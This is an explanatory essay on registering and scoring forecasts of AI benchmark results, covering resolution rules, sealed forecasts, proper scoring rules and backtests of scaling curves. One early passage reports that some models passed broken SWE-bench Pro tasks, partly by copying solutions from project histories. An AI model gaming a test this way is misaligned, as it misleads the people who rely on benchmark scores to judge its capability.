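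OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Epoch AI kept publishing them, but now labels its version of the benchmark "Flawed". That version uses 484 of the 500 problems, and Epoch AI substantially upgraded its harness, also in February. A forecast tied to OpenAI's scores would have no result, while one tied to Epoch AI's would be judged using a different harness than the forecaster expected.

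OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the company's earlier recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. An automated review with human checks found 200 broken tasks among the 731 in the public set, and a separate group of engineers found 249. A model that failed every broken task could score at most 73% by the first count and 66% by the second. The best score had already risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so models must have passed some of the broken tasks. Weak tests that accept incomplete work explain part of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models also copied solutions from the projects' histories, and that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for this reason.

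A forecaster can't foresee all these changes but can decide in advance how to handle them. The registered version can stay in force, a named successor can replace it, or the forecast can become void. Keeping the registered version is best if somebody will still run it. Switching to a successor is the riskiest choice because it may have a different ceiling, as FrontierMath did.

The test needs a separate rule for contamination, preferably one that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. The creator of the Manifold market with the $10,000 limit planned to exclude solutions that "seem heavily overfit", which leaves every winner open to dispute. Dates are easier to check. For its Erdős tests, Epoch AI notes that all the published knowledge cutoffs of the models it has evaluated come before the first solution to any of the problems. That rules out answers learned in training, but not answers a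 model finds online during the test.

### Models, testers and deadlines

"The best AI model" can mean a product on sale, a model that exists only inside a company, or a system built for a single test. In 2025, Good Judgment Open asked forecasters *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize*, and the options were six well-known developers and "another organization". The crowd's final forecast gave OpenAI 29% and "another organization" 28%, and "another organization" won. ARC Prize reported that the winner scored 24% at $0.20 per task. The competition was for purpose-built systems running under strict compute limits, so a forecaster thinking only about who had the best general-purpose model was answering a different question.

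In the Manifold market *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, the creator didn't define "model" until late February 2026, about five weeks before the deadline, when the best score was already 84.6%. The definition allowed general-purpose harnesses but not ones built for the benchmark. It is a sensible definition, but people had already traded without it.

The rule should also specify whose test counts. Developers and outside testers can get different scores for the same model, as OpenAI and Epoch AI did for o3, and outside testers can have ties to developers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published text, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. Forecasters should disclose such ties, even though they don't make the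 scores wrong, and must disclose any control they themselves have over the test.

Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026) is a good example of written rules. It is about Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes.

- The source is the "Rank" column of Arena's text leaderboard.
- Forecasting stops on 28 May 2026, and the organisers read the ranking at about 5 p.m. Eastern Time the next day.
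- If models from different organisations tie for first place, the higher score wins, and then the higher number of votes.
- Models that Arena marks "Preliminary" do not count.
- If Arena changes how it presents the data, Good Judgment Open will give further instructions.

The first four rules leave little to argue about. The last lets the organisers decide, which is acceptable when they have no stake in the answer but much less so when the forecaster is also the judge.

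A deadline can refer to the day a developer releases a model, someone runs the test or the score appears, and these can be months apart. The creator of the $10,000 market chose the day someone first reported a method, even if nobody could submit it for verification until much later. For another question on the 2025 ARC Prize, Good Judgment Open said it would move the closing date if the organisers postponed theirs. Moving the date is reasonable for a competition with a fixed end, but it would give the models extra time in a forecast of how fast scores rise.

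The forecaster also needs a rule for what happens if nobody publishes a score. If testers have tried new models and none beat the record, the old record is the result. If nobody has tested any new models, there is no result, and the forecast should be void. But a developer that forecasts its own model's score can then avoid a miss by not publishing the score. For these forecasts, the rule should count an unpublished score as a miss, or an outside tester should have access to the model and money for the run.

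### Proving the date

A public post is the simplest proof that a forecast came before the result, but the author can often edit or delete the post. Saving a copy with a web archive such as the Wayback Machine fixes this, because the archive records when it saved the copy. A version-controlled repository keeps every earlier draft of a file, but its dates normally come from the author's computer, and the owner can rewrite the history. It is good evidence only if someone else holds a copy or a dated record.

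Some forecasters may want to keep their forecasts secret, such as a developer that doesn't want to reveal the size of its next model. They can publish a cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard program computes from the file containing the forecast. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whatever the file's length. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string.

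The forecaster writes the whole registration in a file, adds a long random string, computes the file's hash and posts the hash publicly. After the result is known, the forecaster releases the file, and anyone can hash it again and check that it matches. Without the random string, others could guess the forecast early. If the only secret were a score between 0.0% and 100.0%, there would be 1,001 possible files, and a laptop could hash them all in less than a second to find the match. A random string of 128 bits multiplies the number of possible files by about 3 × 10³⁸.

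The hash doesn't contain a trustworthy date, so the proof still depends on where and when the forecaster posted it.

### Sealing many forecasts and opening one

A forecaster can cheat with sealed forecasts even when the dates are genuine. Suppose someone divides the scale from 0% to 100% into 20 bands, writes a forecast for each band and posts a hash of each forecast. One of them has to be right, so when the score comes out, the forecaster reveals that one and never mentions the others. The same method can fake a longer record. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers, so a person who seals all of them is certain to have a perfect one. Registries that let authors keep plans private, such as OSF and AsPredicted, have the same weakness if readers see only the plans that authors choose to release.

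The remedy is for the forecaster to publish a complete numbered list of the sealed forecasts before any result exists, with a title for each and the date on which the forecaster will reveal them all. Any forecast still sealed after that date counts as a miss. Putting all the forecasts in one file with one hash helps, because forecasters then can't prove they made a correct forecast without revealing the rest. Forecasts added later get the next numbers on the same public list.

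Nothing stops a forecaster from keeping a second list under another name. Readers should therefore give little weight to a sealed forecast that an unknown account reveals only after it has come true. They can give more weight to a forecaster who announced the list under their own name and whose misses are public.

### When tight rules defeat the question

Each condition added to a registration raises the chance that at least one will no longer make sense at the deadline. With ten conditions, each with an independent 95% chance of still making sense, the chance that all ten do is about 60%. If any fail, the forecaster may be left with a voided forecast or a verdict that is technically correct but useless.

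In April 2026, traders on Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* argued about which systems should count. Somebody had used a simple harness to get about 80% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.6. The market was meant to find out which lab had the best model, and its creator worried that if ARC Prize verified results like this, it would resolve in favour of whichever lab's model first came with a submitted harness. The creator leaned towards counting only fairly plain language models. One trader replied that nobody could objectively define "scaffolding", another word for such a harness. Another wanted to settle everything by the official leaderboard.

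Similarly, o3's score of 87.5% does not count as a success under a strict cost limit. That limit is appropriate for predicting who would meet the conditions of a prize, but strange for finding out whether AI could solve the puzzles at all.

These cases are a good argument for writing down a forecast's purpose, but a weaker one for loose rules. Loose rules let people choose an interpretation after they know the result, which registration is supposed to prevent. A reasonable compromise is to keep the rules tight and name a judge with no stake in the outcome. The judge may void the forecast if applying the rules literally would plainly defeat its purpose, but may never change a failure into a success. The forecaster should also publish any voided forecasts, so that readers can see whether this happens suspiciously often.

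### A specimen registration

Writing exact rules is harder than it sounds. When Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students fill in their template for predictive modelling, several listed options where the form required a decision, and some forgot to say how they would average their measure of success. The example below uses two of the template's questions, about earlier access to the test data and later changes of plan. Its benchmark, institute and numbers are invented.

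| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Number | Forecast 3 of 5. The public list gives all five titles, and all five texts are open. |
| Date and proof | 15 October 2026. The full text is on the forecaster's website, with a copy in a public web archive. |
| Forecaster | An independent researcher with no financial interest in any AI developer and no control over the test. |
| Earlier access | The forecaster has seen no test tasks and no unpublished scores. |
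| Purpose | To predict how well AI models on general sale will plan port traffic without specialised help. |
| Forecast | The best qualifying score at the deadline. 10th percentile 38%, median 52%, 90th percentile 67%. |
| Score today | 31%. |
| Benchmark | PortPlan version 1.2, all 200 private tasks. |
| Measure | The percentage of tasks with full credit. Partial credit does not count. A task without a valid score counts as zero, and the total stays at 200. |
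| Harness | The Quay Institute's standard harness, release 2.1, at the model's highest reasoning setting. Scores from any other harness do not count. |
| Attempts | One per task. If the institute publishes several full runs of a model, the result is their average. |
| Spending | At most $20 per task at the developer's public prices. A task that goes over the limit counts as a failure. |
| Models | Any general-purpose model that the public can buy access to by the deadline. Internal models and models trained specially for PortPlan do not count. |
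| Tester | The Quay Institute only. Scores that developers report themselves do not count. |
| Cheating | An attempt that meets the institute's published definition of cheating, as of today, counts as a failure. |
| Contamination | A model does not qualify if the institute announces by the deadline that the model had access to test tasks or answers. |
| Deadline | The forecaster reads the institute's public leaderboard at 17:00 UTC on 30 June 2027 and archives a copy. Later scores do not count, even for models released earlier. |
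| Ties | A tie for first place makes no difference, because the forecast concerns the score and not the model. |
| New version | Only version 1.2 scores count. If the institute stops running version 1.2 before it has tested any new model, the forecast is void. |
| Flawed tasks | The version 1.2 score stands. If the institute finds by the deadline that more than 10% of tasks are faulty, the forecaster reports this beside the result. |
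| No new record | If the institute has tested at least one new qualifying model on version 1.2 and none has beaten 31%, the result is 31%. If it has tested none, the forecast is void. |
| Scoring | The formula on the public list, which is the same for all five forecasts. |
| Judge | A named statistician with no stake in the result, who may declare the forecast void with written reasons but may not change the score. |
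| Changes | None to this text. A revised forecast gets a new number on the public list, and this one still counts. |

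## How should a forecast be scored, and against what?

A registration settles which number counts as the result, but judging the forecast also requires a scoring formula. A badly chosen formula rewards people for stating probabilities they don't believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that in 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier set out to find a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

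### Yes-or-no questions

The Brier score is (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives a 70% chance that the best score on a benchmark will pass 65% gets 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it doesn't. A person who knows nothing can always say 50% and get 0.25. (Some tournaments add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every figure.)

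To see why honesty pays, let p be the probability the forecaster really believes and q the one they state. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, works out the score they should expect:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) doesn't contain q, so the forecaster's report can't change it. The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so any dishonest report makes the expected score worse. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

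Plausible formulas can fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between q and y, a forecaster who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so they would exaggerate. Counting the share of correct calls also fails, because forecasts of 51% and 99% earn the same credit.

The proof also assumes that p stays the same whatever the forecaster states. John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. The assumption fails for a developer who can delay a model to make a forecast come true, so such forecasters need different scoring rules.

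The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, it is proper, but it penalizes false certainty much more heavily. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0% get Brier scores of 0.98 and 1, but log scores of 4.6 and infinity. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

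### Numerical forecasts

Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 70%. Forecaster A had predicted a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 5, and Forecaster B had predicted one with mean 60 and standard deviation 15. Both means were too low, and A was also much too confident.

For a numerical forecast, the log score is −ln of the probability density at the result. With a normal distribution of mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a result x, it comes to

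ln(σ√(2π)) + (x − μ)² / (2σ²)

The left-hand term increases with the width of the distribution, and the right-hand term increases with the result's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. A scores 2.53 + 8.00 = 10.53 and B scores 3.63 + 0.22 = 3.85, where lower is better. (Some authors leave out the minus sign, so that higher is better.) The gap of 6.68 means that B gave results close to 70% about 800 times the probability A did, since e^6.68 is about 800. This is a likelihood ratio, so the difference between two log scores measures how strongly a result favours one forecasting method over another.

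The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, builds on the Brier score. A distribution implies a probability that the result will be at or below 40%, at or below 41%, and so on. The CRPS takes the Brier score for each possible threshold t and integrates over all of them:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{x ≤ t})² dt

Here F(t) is the forecast probability of a result at or below t, and 1{x ≤ t} is 1 if the actual result is at or below t and 0 otherwise. For normal distributions, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a formula that needs no integration. With z = (x − μ)/σ, and with φ and Φ for the density and cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, it is

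CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

The result is four standard deviations from A's mean, so z = 4, the bracket is about 3.44 and A's CRPS is 17.2 percentage points. B's is 6.1. The CRPS of a single-number forecast equals the size of its miss, so A's narrow distribution scored only slightly better than a single number that missed by the same 20 points.

The table shows how the same two forecasts would have fared with other results.

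| Result | Log score, A | Log score, B | CRPS, A | CRPS, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52% | 2.61 | 3.77 | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| 57% | 3.51 | 3.65 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 70% | 10.53 | 3.85 | 17.2 | 6.1 |
| 90% | 34.53 | 5.63 | 37.2 | 21.8 |

If the result is 52%, A's confident forecast does better under both scores. If it is 90%, A's log score is so bad that dozens of good forecasts could not offset it in the average, while A's CRPS grows only about as fast as the miss. At 57%, the two scores rank the forecasters differently. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the registration should specify which score will be used.

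Researchers have long disagreed about which score to use. The statistician José-Miguel Bernardo held that only the probability density a forecast assigns to the true value should count, which leads to the log score. Atmospheric scientists wanted credit for near misses, which the CRPS gives. The economist Reinhard Selten objected to the log score because it has no upper limit and reacts strongly to tiny changes in the forecast. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) repeats his criticism.

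The log score also has a practical problem on benchmarks. On a test with 200 tasks and one attempt at each, the score must be a multiple of half a percentage point. A forecaster can put tall, narrow spikes of density on those values and get an excellent log score without knowing anything. Gneiting and Raftery report that this happened in a forecasting challenge in 2005. The problem disappears if forecasters give probabilities for the possible scores themselves, or if the organisers use the CRPS. The CRPS seems the better default for most benchmark forecasts, because few people have thought hard about the far tails of their distributions.

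Many registrations give only a few percentiles. These can be scored with Gneiting and Raftery's interval score, where lower is better. For an 80% interval, the score is the width of the interval plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it. An interval from 38% to 67% is 29 points wide, so if the result is 70%, the forecast scores 29 + 10 × 3 = 59. This discourages forecasters from giving very wide intervals, or narrow ones that are likely to miss.

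### Misses near the ceiling

A forecast of 50% and a result of 55% differ by five points, as do a forecast of 94% and a result of 99%. But the model fails a tenth fewer tasks than predicted in the first case and five-sixths fewer in the second. Someone deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised would care far more about the second difference.

Percentage-point error understates misses near 0% and 100%, and log-odds error corrects for this. The log-odds of a score s, written as a fraction, are ln(s/(1 − s)), and the log-odds error is the difference between the forecast's log-odds and the result's. The error is 0.20 between 50% and 55% but 1.84 between 94% and 99%, although both gaps are five percentage points. The correction is the same near zero, where scores on hard new benchmarks start.

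To score a whole distribution this way, the forecaster can state it in log-odds, and the judge can compute the CRPS on that scale. Using log-odds also keeps the forecast from giving any probability to impossible scores. On the percentage scale, a normal distribution with mean 95 and standard deviation 5 gives a 16% chance to scores above 100%. The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the same on either scale, because changing the scale multiplies both densities at the result by the same factor.

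Log-odds cause their own problems near 0% and 100%. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so scorers usually add half a task to both the passes and the failures. Log-odds are also noisier there. On 200 tasks, going from 100 passes to 101 raises the log-odds by 0.02, while going from 198 to 199 raises them by 0.70, so one badly written task could decide the verdict. A ceiling below 100% also distorts log-odds. FrontierMath's 40.7% has log-odds of −0.38 measured against 100%, but about 0.9 measured against the old version's ceiling of about 57%.

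### What a forecast has to beat

A CRPS of 6.1 means little until we know what a simple method would have scored. Weather forecasters compare their forecasts with the local historical record for the date. Benchmark results have no such stable record, so forecasters need other comparisons.

The persistence baseline predicts that the best score will stay where it is today. A straight-line extrapolation continues the recent rise. In a crowd median, individual mistakes partly cancel. Suppose the best score was 25% two years before the result and 40% one year before, and the crowd's median was 62%. The skill scores below are 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's CRPS to the baseline's, so 1 is a perfect forecast, 0 is as good as the baseline and a negative number is worse than the baseline.

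| Baseline | Prediction | Miss (result 70%) | Skill of A | Skill of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persistence | 40% | 30 points | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Straight line | 55% | 15 points | −0.15 | 0.60 |
| Crowd median | 62% | 8 points | −1.15 | 0.24 |

A comfortably beats persistence, the forecast that the score won't change, but loses to a straight-line extrapolation. Persistence is a weak baseline when scores rise fast. For example, it would have predicted 2% on the 2025 FrontierMath question. It is much stronger over a few weeks, or on a benchmark whose best score has stalled.

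The baselines need to be registered too, because a forecaster who chooses the straight line after seeing the result can choose a weak one. The line above, for example, would predict 57% if it were drawn in log-odds. A single-number baseline is also a little too easy to beat, because it gets no credit for expressing uncertainty, so it is fairer to give it a spread based on its past errors. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, so organisers should rank forecasters by the underlying score.

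The crowd's forecast is usually the hardest baseline to match, but only if the forecaster hasn't copied it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) makes this point about AI systems that find human forecasts online and then "match" them. It suggests showing everyone the crowd's forecast and measuring only how much they improve on it.

How skilled a forecaster looks also depends on which crowd it is compared with. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave 200 questions to language models, members of the public and superforecasters. The best models of the time did about as well as the public's median and significantly worse than the superforecasters' median. A comparison with the public alone would have made the models look like competent forecasters.

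These comparisons are fair only if all forecasters answer the same questions. A forecaster who knows only that certain events happen 5% of the time, and gives each a 5% chance, gets an average Brier score of 0.0475, while one who gives 50% on coin flips gets a worse score of 0.25 despite being equally well informed. Forecasters who choose their own questions can therefore look skilled by choosing easy ones. *ForecastBench* addresses this by filling in a standard answer wherever a model skips a question.

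### Five benchmarks and one new model

A single model release can raise scores on several benchmarks at once, so a forecaster who gets five benchmarks right in one year may not have passed five independent tests. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the best reported scores jumped on both FrontierMath and the first ARC-AGI benchmark. Anyone who had expected a strong model that winter was right about both because of that one expectation.

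Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, describe the extreme case. If events come in blocks of b that always turn out the same way, then m events are worth only m/b. For partial correlation, a standard formula says that n forecast errors, each pair with correlation ρ, tell us as much about the average error as this number of independent ones:

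n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.3 independent benchmarks. Adding more barely helps, since even a thousand in the same year would be worth less than 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The 0.7 is only an illustration, and the true figure probably varies from year to year.

When outcomes are correlated, a forecaster can also win by gambling. Adapting an example from Frongillo and colleagues, suppose there is an even chance that a powerful model comes out by December. If it does, each of many benchmarks has a 75% chance of passing some threshold, and if it doesn't, each has a 25% chance. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who assumes the model will come out says 75% every time, for an expected score of 0.19 if it does and 0.44 if it doesn't. The gambler's average is worse, at 0.31, but the gambler will probably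 beat the honest forecaster if the model comes out. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning.

Their remedy is to test forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecast dates as well as new deadlines, so that no single event determines all the results.

### The best of several hundred

Even honest forecasters answering independent questions can look skilled through luck alone. Suppose 400 people each have a one-in-three chance of landing within five points of the result on each of five unrelated questions. On average, 400/3⁵, or about 1.6 of them, will get all five, and there is about an 80% chance that at least one will.

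Longer contests help identify the best forecasters less than one would expect. Aldous simulated tournaments with 300 forecasters and 100 yes-or-no questions. The forecasters' typical errors in estimating the true probabilities ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the hundredth most accurate of the 300, and the most accurate forecasters never won. The most accurate forecasters gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same score. The less accurate forecasters' answers varied more, and a few scored better because they happened to err in the direction of what occurred.

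The result depends on how accurate the forecasters are. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, with errors from 15 to 45 points, the better forecasters won more often. His model also made forecasters' errors independent, though he concedes that real forecasters share evidence and so tend to err in the same direction. When the model compares two forecasters, the one whose typical error is five points smaller gets the better score about 75% of the time. As evidence that skill lasts in real tournaments, Aldous quotes research in which superforecasters, picked for one year's results, stayed accurate over hundreds of later questions. A tournament should therefore pick the winners in one round and judge them in the next.

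### How many outcomes a calibration claim needs

Five independent outcomes are too few to test reliably whether a forecaster's 80% intervals contain the result 80% of the time. An overconfident forecaster whose intervals contain the result only half the time will still get at least four of the five right 19% of the time. A perfectly calibrated forecaster will get three or fewer right 26% of the time.

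Distinguishing true coverage of 80% from 60% with reasonable reliability takes roughly 30 independent outcomes. Estimating coverage to within ten percentage points takes about 60, and to within five points about 250. Adding forecasters doesn't reduce these numbers. The 132 intervals that Binksmith and colleagues collected for FrontierMath all concerned one outcome, so a different score could have made most of them miss.

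Calibration alone is also a poor guide to usefulness. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Giving each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster looks miscalibrated, because 20% of the favourites won rather than 10%, but has the better total Brier score, 0.85 against 0.99. Gneiting and Raftery's standard is to make forecasts as narrow as possible while keeping them calibrated.

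If a year of benchmark questions yields one or two independent outcomes, a forecaster who registers only annual forecasts will need 15 to 30 years to collect 30 independent outcomes. Shorter deadlines would help somewhat, but one long-expected model can still dominate the results for several quarters in a row.

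## Do curves that fit past results predict later ones?

Researchers have backtested formulas for benchmark scores on thousands of models, and a few have published their curves and later checked them against new models. Average scores across many tasks have been fairly predictable, but forecasts for single tasks and for the pace of progress have often been wrong.

### The two-step method

Most formulas for predicting benchmark scores work in two steps. The forecaster predicts a quantity that changes smoothly, such as loss or a general measure of capability, from training compute or the release date. An S-shaped curve then converts that quantity into a score. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, use a straight line followed by a logistic curve:

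z = a + b·x

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c + d·z)))

Here x is the release date or the logarithm of training compute, z is the capability measure and y is the benchmark score as a fraction. They fit a and b only to models that were the best of their time, because they want to predict the best score. They fit c and d to every model with a known score. The log-odds of the score, c + d·z, rise linearly with capability, so the score itself changes fastest at 50% and very little near 0% and 100%.

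For example, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* gives this curve for a task in which a model must unscramble the letters of a word:

log-odds of the score = 2.00·log₁₀(C) − 6.11

C expresses the model's capability as the amount of compute, in units of 10²¹ FLOP, that Meta's Llama 2 models would have needed to perform equally well. At C = 84, the level of the smallest Llama 2 model, the curve gives a score of 9%. It gives 43% at ten times that level and 85% at a hundred times. A plot of only the raw scores up to 9% would show very little change, although the log-odds had been rising steadily.

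Using z as an intermediate step helps when benchmark scores are scarce. A new benchmark may have scores for only a dozen models, while many more models have a known release date and capability rating. The forecaster can use the larger group to estimate how fast capability grows, and needs the dozen only to relate capability to benchmark scores.

Errors in z change the forecast most in the middle of the curve. If the forecaster overestimates C by a factor of two, the log-odds in the example are 0.6 too high. The forecast is then 9% when the true score is 5%, and 65% when the true score is 50%.

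### What to put in the middle

Loss is an obvious choice for z, but developers measure it on different texts and often don't publish it. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), a summary of work by David Owen, estimates it instead from the number of parameters N and training tokens D. The usual formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is again the irreducible loss and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to training runs. Owen then converts each loss into "scaled compute", the least compute that could have reached it. This puts a small model trained on a huge amount of text on the same scale as a large one trained on less.

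Another option is to combine a model's results on several standard benchmarks. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. *Observational Scaling Laws* applied it to 77 models and eight benchmarks. The leading sum, called PC-1, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three such sums together accounted for about 97%. So a model that does well on one of these benchmarks usually does well on the others.

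This approach also copes with the fact that some developers get more out of their compute than others. For a family of models f, the paper assumes

S = θ_f·log(C) + ν_f

where S is capability and C is now the training compute actually used. Each family has its own θ_f and ν_f, but the curve from S to a benchmark score is the same for all of them. Within most families, PC-1 followed a straight line in log-compute closely.

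Pimpale and colleagues also try the Elo rating from Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, which is available for almost every well-known model. Unlike a sum of benchmark scores, the rating has no maximum. But it is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool, so a predicted rating for next year describes how a model would rank against today's models.

### Backtests on larger models and on later ones

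A backtest can hide the largest models to test whether a curve still holds at larger scales, or hide the newest to test whether it still holds when developers change how they train models.

Owen's data covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spread over five orders of magnitude of compute, with scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. He left out the largest models, fitted an S-shaped curve to the smaller ones, and used it to predict the scores of models with up to ten times the compute. His predictions of aggregate scores were off by 6 percentage points on average, and the error grew as he extrapolated further.

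Individual tasks were less predictable. Over half could be predicted to within 10%, but some errors were far larger, especially on multiple-choice tasks. Averaging partly explains why aggregate scores were easier to predict. If a forecaster typically misses each of 25 tasks by 15 points, and the errors are independent, the average will typically be off by only 3. Real errors are partly shared across tasks, so averaging helps less than that. Owen's curves beat chance and a simple average for each task, but they needed results from models that had already made some progress. It is hard to tell from models near the bottom of a steep curve where scores will start to rise quickly.

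In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) held back the newest models instead. They wanted to know what score a developer can attain with a given amount of compute after post-training, the further training that teaches a raw text predictor to follow instructions or reason through problems. They fitted an S-shaped curve so that 98% of models would lie on or below it, because a curve through the best scores would depend too much on a few outliers.

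Researchers sorted models on a public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted the curve in one period and tested it in the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models on or below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That is a good result, though a two-point shortfall would mean that 4% of new models beat the curve instead of the intended 2%. On the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark, the curve kept moving upwards, so new models beat the old curve too often.

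Their comparison of models before and after post-training suggests why. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, models were already close to the attainable score before post-training. On the MATH problems they were far below it, so better post-training could raise scores more without extra compute. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP can score 54% on these problems, but that figure will probably become too low as post-training improves.

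Each test period lasted three months, which is a short time for training methods to change. Zhang and colleagues also compared old and new models only where their compute ranges overlapped, to avoid extrapolating. The test therefore shows that the relation between compute and attainable scores was fairly stable over a few months, but not that the curve holds for models larger than any in the fit.

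They also tried a more flexible curve, but it didn't improve the predictions. It fitted the old models about as well as the S-shaped curve, and the share of later models it covered was off by 2.4 points, slightly more than the S-shaped curve's 2.2. Compute did help with prediction, since a flat line that ignored it was off by 3.6 points.

Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods on 38 models and the six benchmarks from the same leaderboard. They divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the fit and repeated. The table gives root-mean-square errors, in percentage points, for the best models of their time. This measure gives extra weight to large misses.

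| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods start from the date and ignore compute. One likely reason they do better is that the date also reflects improvements in training methods, which a formula based on compute alone leaves out. Their success is therefore stronger evidence for the calendar claim than for scaling laws.

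The differences between methods may be partly noise, since few models are ever the best of their time. Some test windows were also as short as two months, and an error of 8 or 9 points over so short a period gives little reassurance about a forecast a year ahead.

### Curves registered before the models existed

*Observational Scaling Laws* includes both a backtest and a registered test of the same curves. The backtest usually used 47 models, trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, to predict the results of 30 larger ones. The paper gives mean squared errors, and the table below shows their square roots in percentage points. All four tasks had a reputation for "emergence", meaning that weak models fail almost completely and stronger ones suddenly succeed.

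| Task | Models in the fit | Hidden models, capability curve | Hidden models, compute-only curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unscrambling words | 1.1 | 6.3 | 11.4 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 1.3 | 5.7 | 14.5 |
| Subtracting three-digit numbers | 8.1 | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 5.3 | 9.9 | 34.6 |

On the two language tasks, the errors on the hidden models were four to six times as large as the errors on the models used to fit the curves. Anyone who judged the curves only by their fit to the known points would have been much too confident. Most of the weaker models scored close to zero on these tasks, and almost any curve that starts low will fit those scores.

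The capability curves still did much better than the compute-only ones. But the researchers made some of their choices after seeing results. They used three principal components partly because three gave the best performance across most of their experiments. They also lowered the compute limit for the arithmetic tasks, because the usual limit included so many nearly perfect models that the prediction became trivial. That change made the test harder, but it still depended on the data.

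Registration removed this problem for later models. The researchers published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them after four months. By 1 September they had collected 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was much larger than any model used in the fit. They report that the curves extrapolated accurately on the four emergent tasks. They plot the new models on those curves but don't give a separate error for them, so readers can't compare the registered test with the backtest exactly. On grade-school mathematics problems, the predictions for models that answered without step-by-step reasoning were "a bit off", though still better than predictions from compute.

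The registered formulas also need the new model's scores on standard benchmarks, so someone had to run Llama 3.1 on those before predicting how well it would unscramble words. The registration therefore tested only whether capability, as measured by those benchmarks, predicts scores on other tasks. Its success is good evidence that scores on different benchmarks rise together in a regular way, but it doesn't show how capable next year's models will be, because the forecaster learns that by testing them.

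### A forecast for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for next year's models based on release date and Arena rating. They used this method, which had come second in their backtest, because developers rarely publish compute figures any more and many leading models lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate PC-1.

They made separate forecasts for simple and highly tuned harnesses because the difference in scores was already large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their own simple harness, while the best public system known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

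| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, little tuning | Forecast for January 2026, best public systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none |

The 87% forecast is the easiest to check. When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, the best published score was 80.9%, so the forecast was about six points too high. A persistence forecast, which assumes no change from the starting score of 62.2%, would have been about 19 points too low. In log-odds the errors are 0.46 and 0.95, so the forecast looks less impressive on that scale but still clearly better than persistence.

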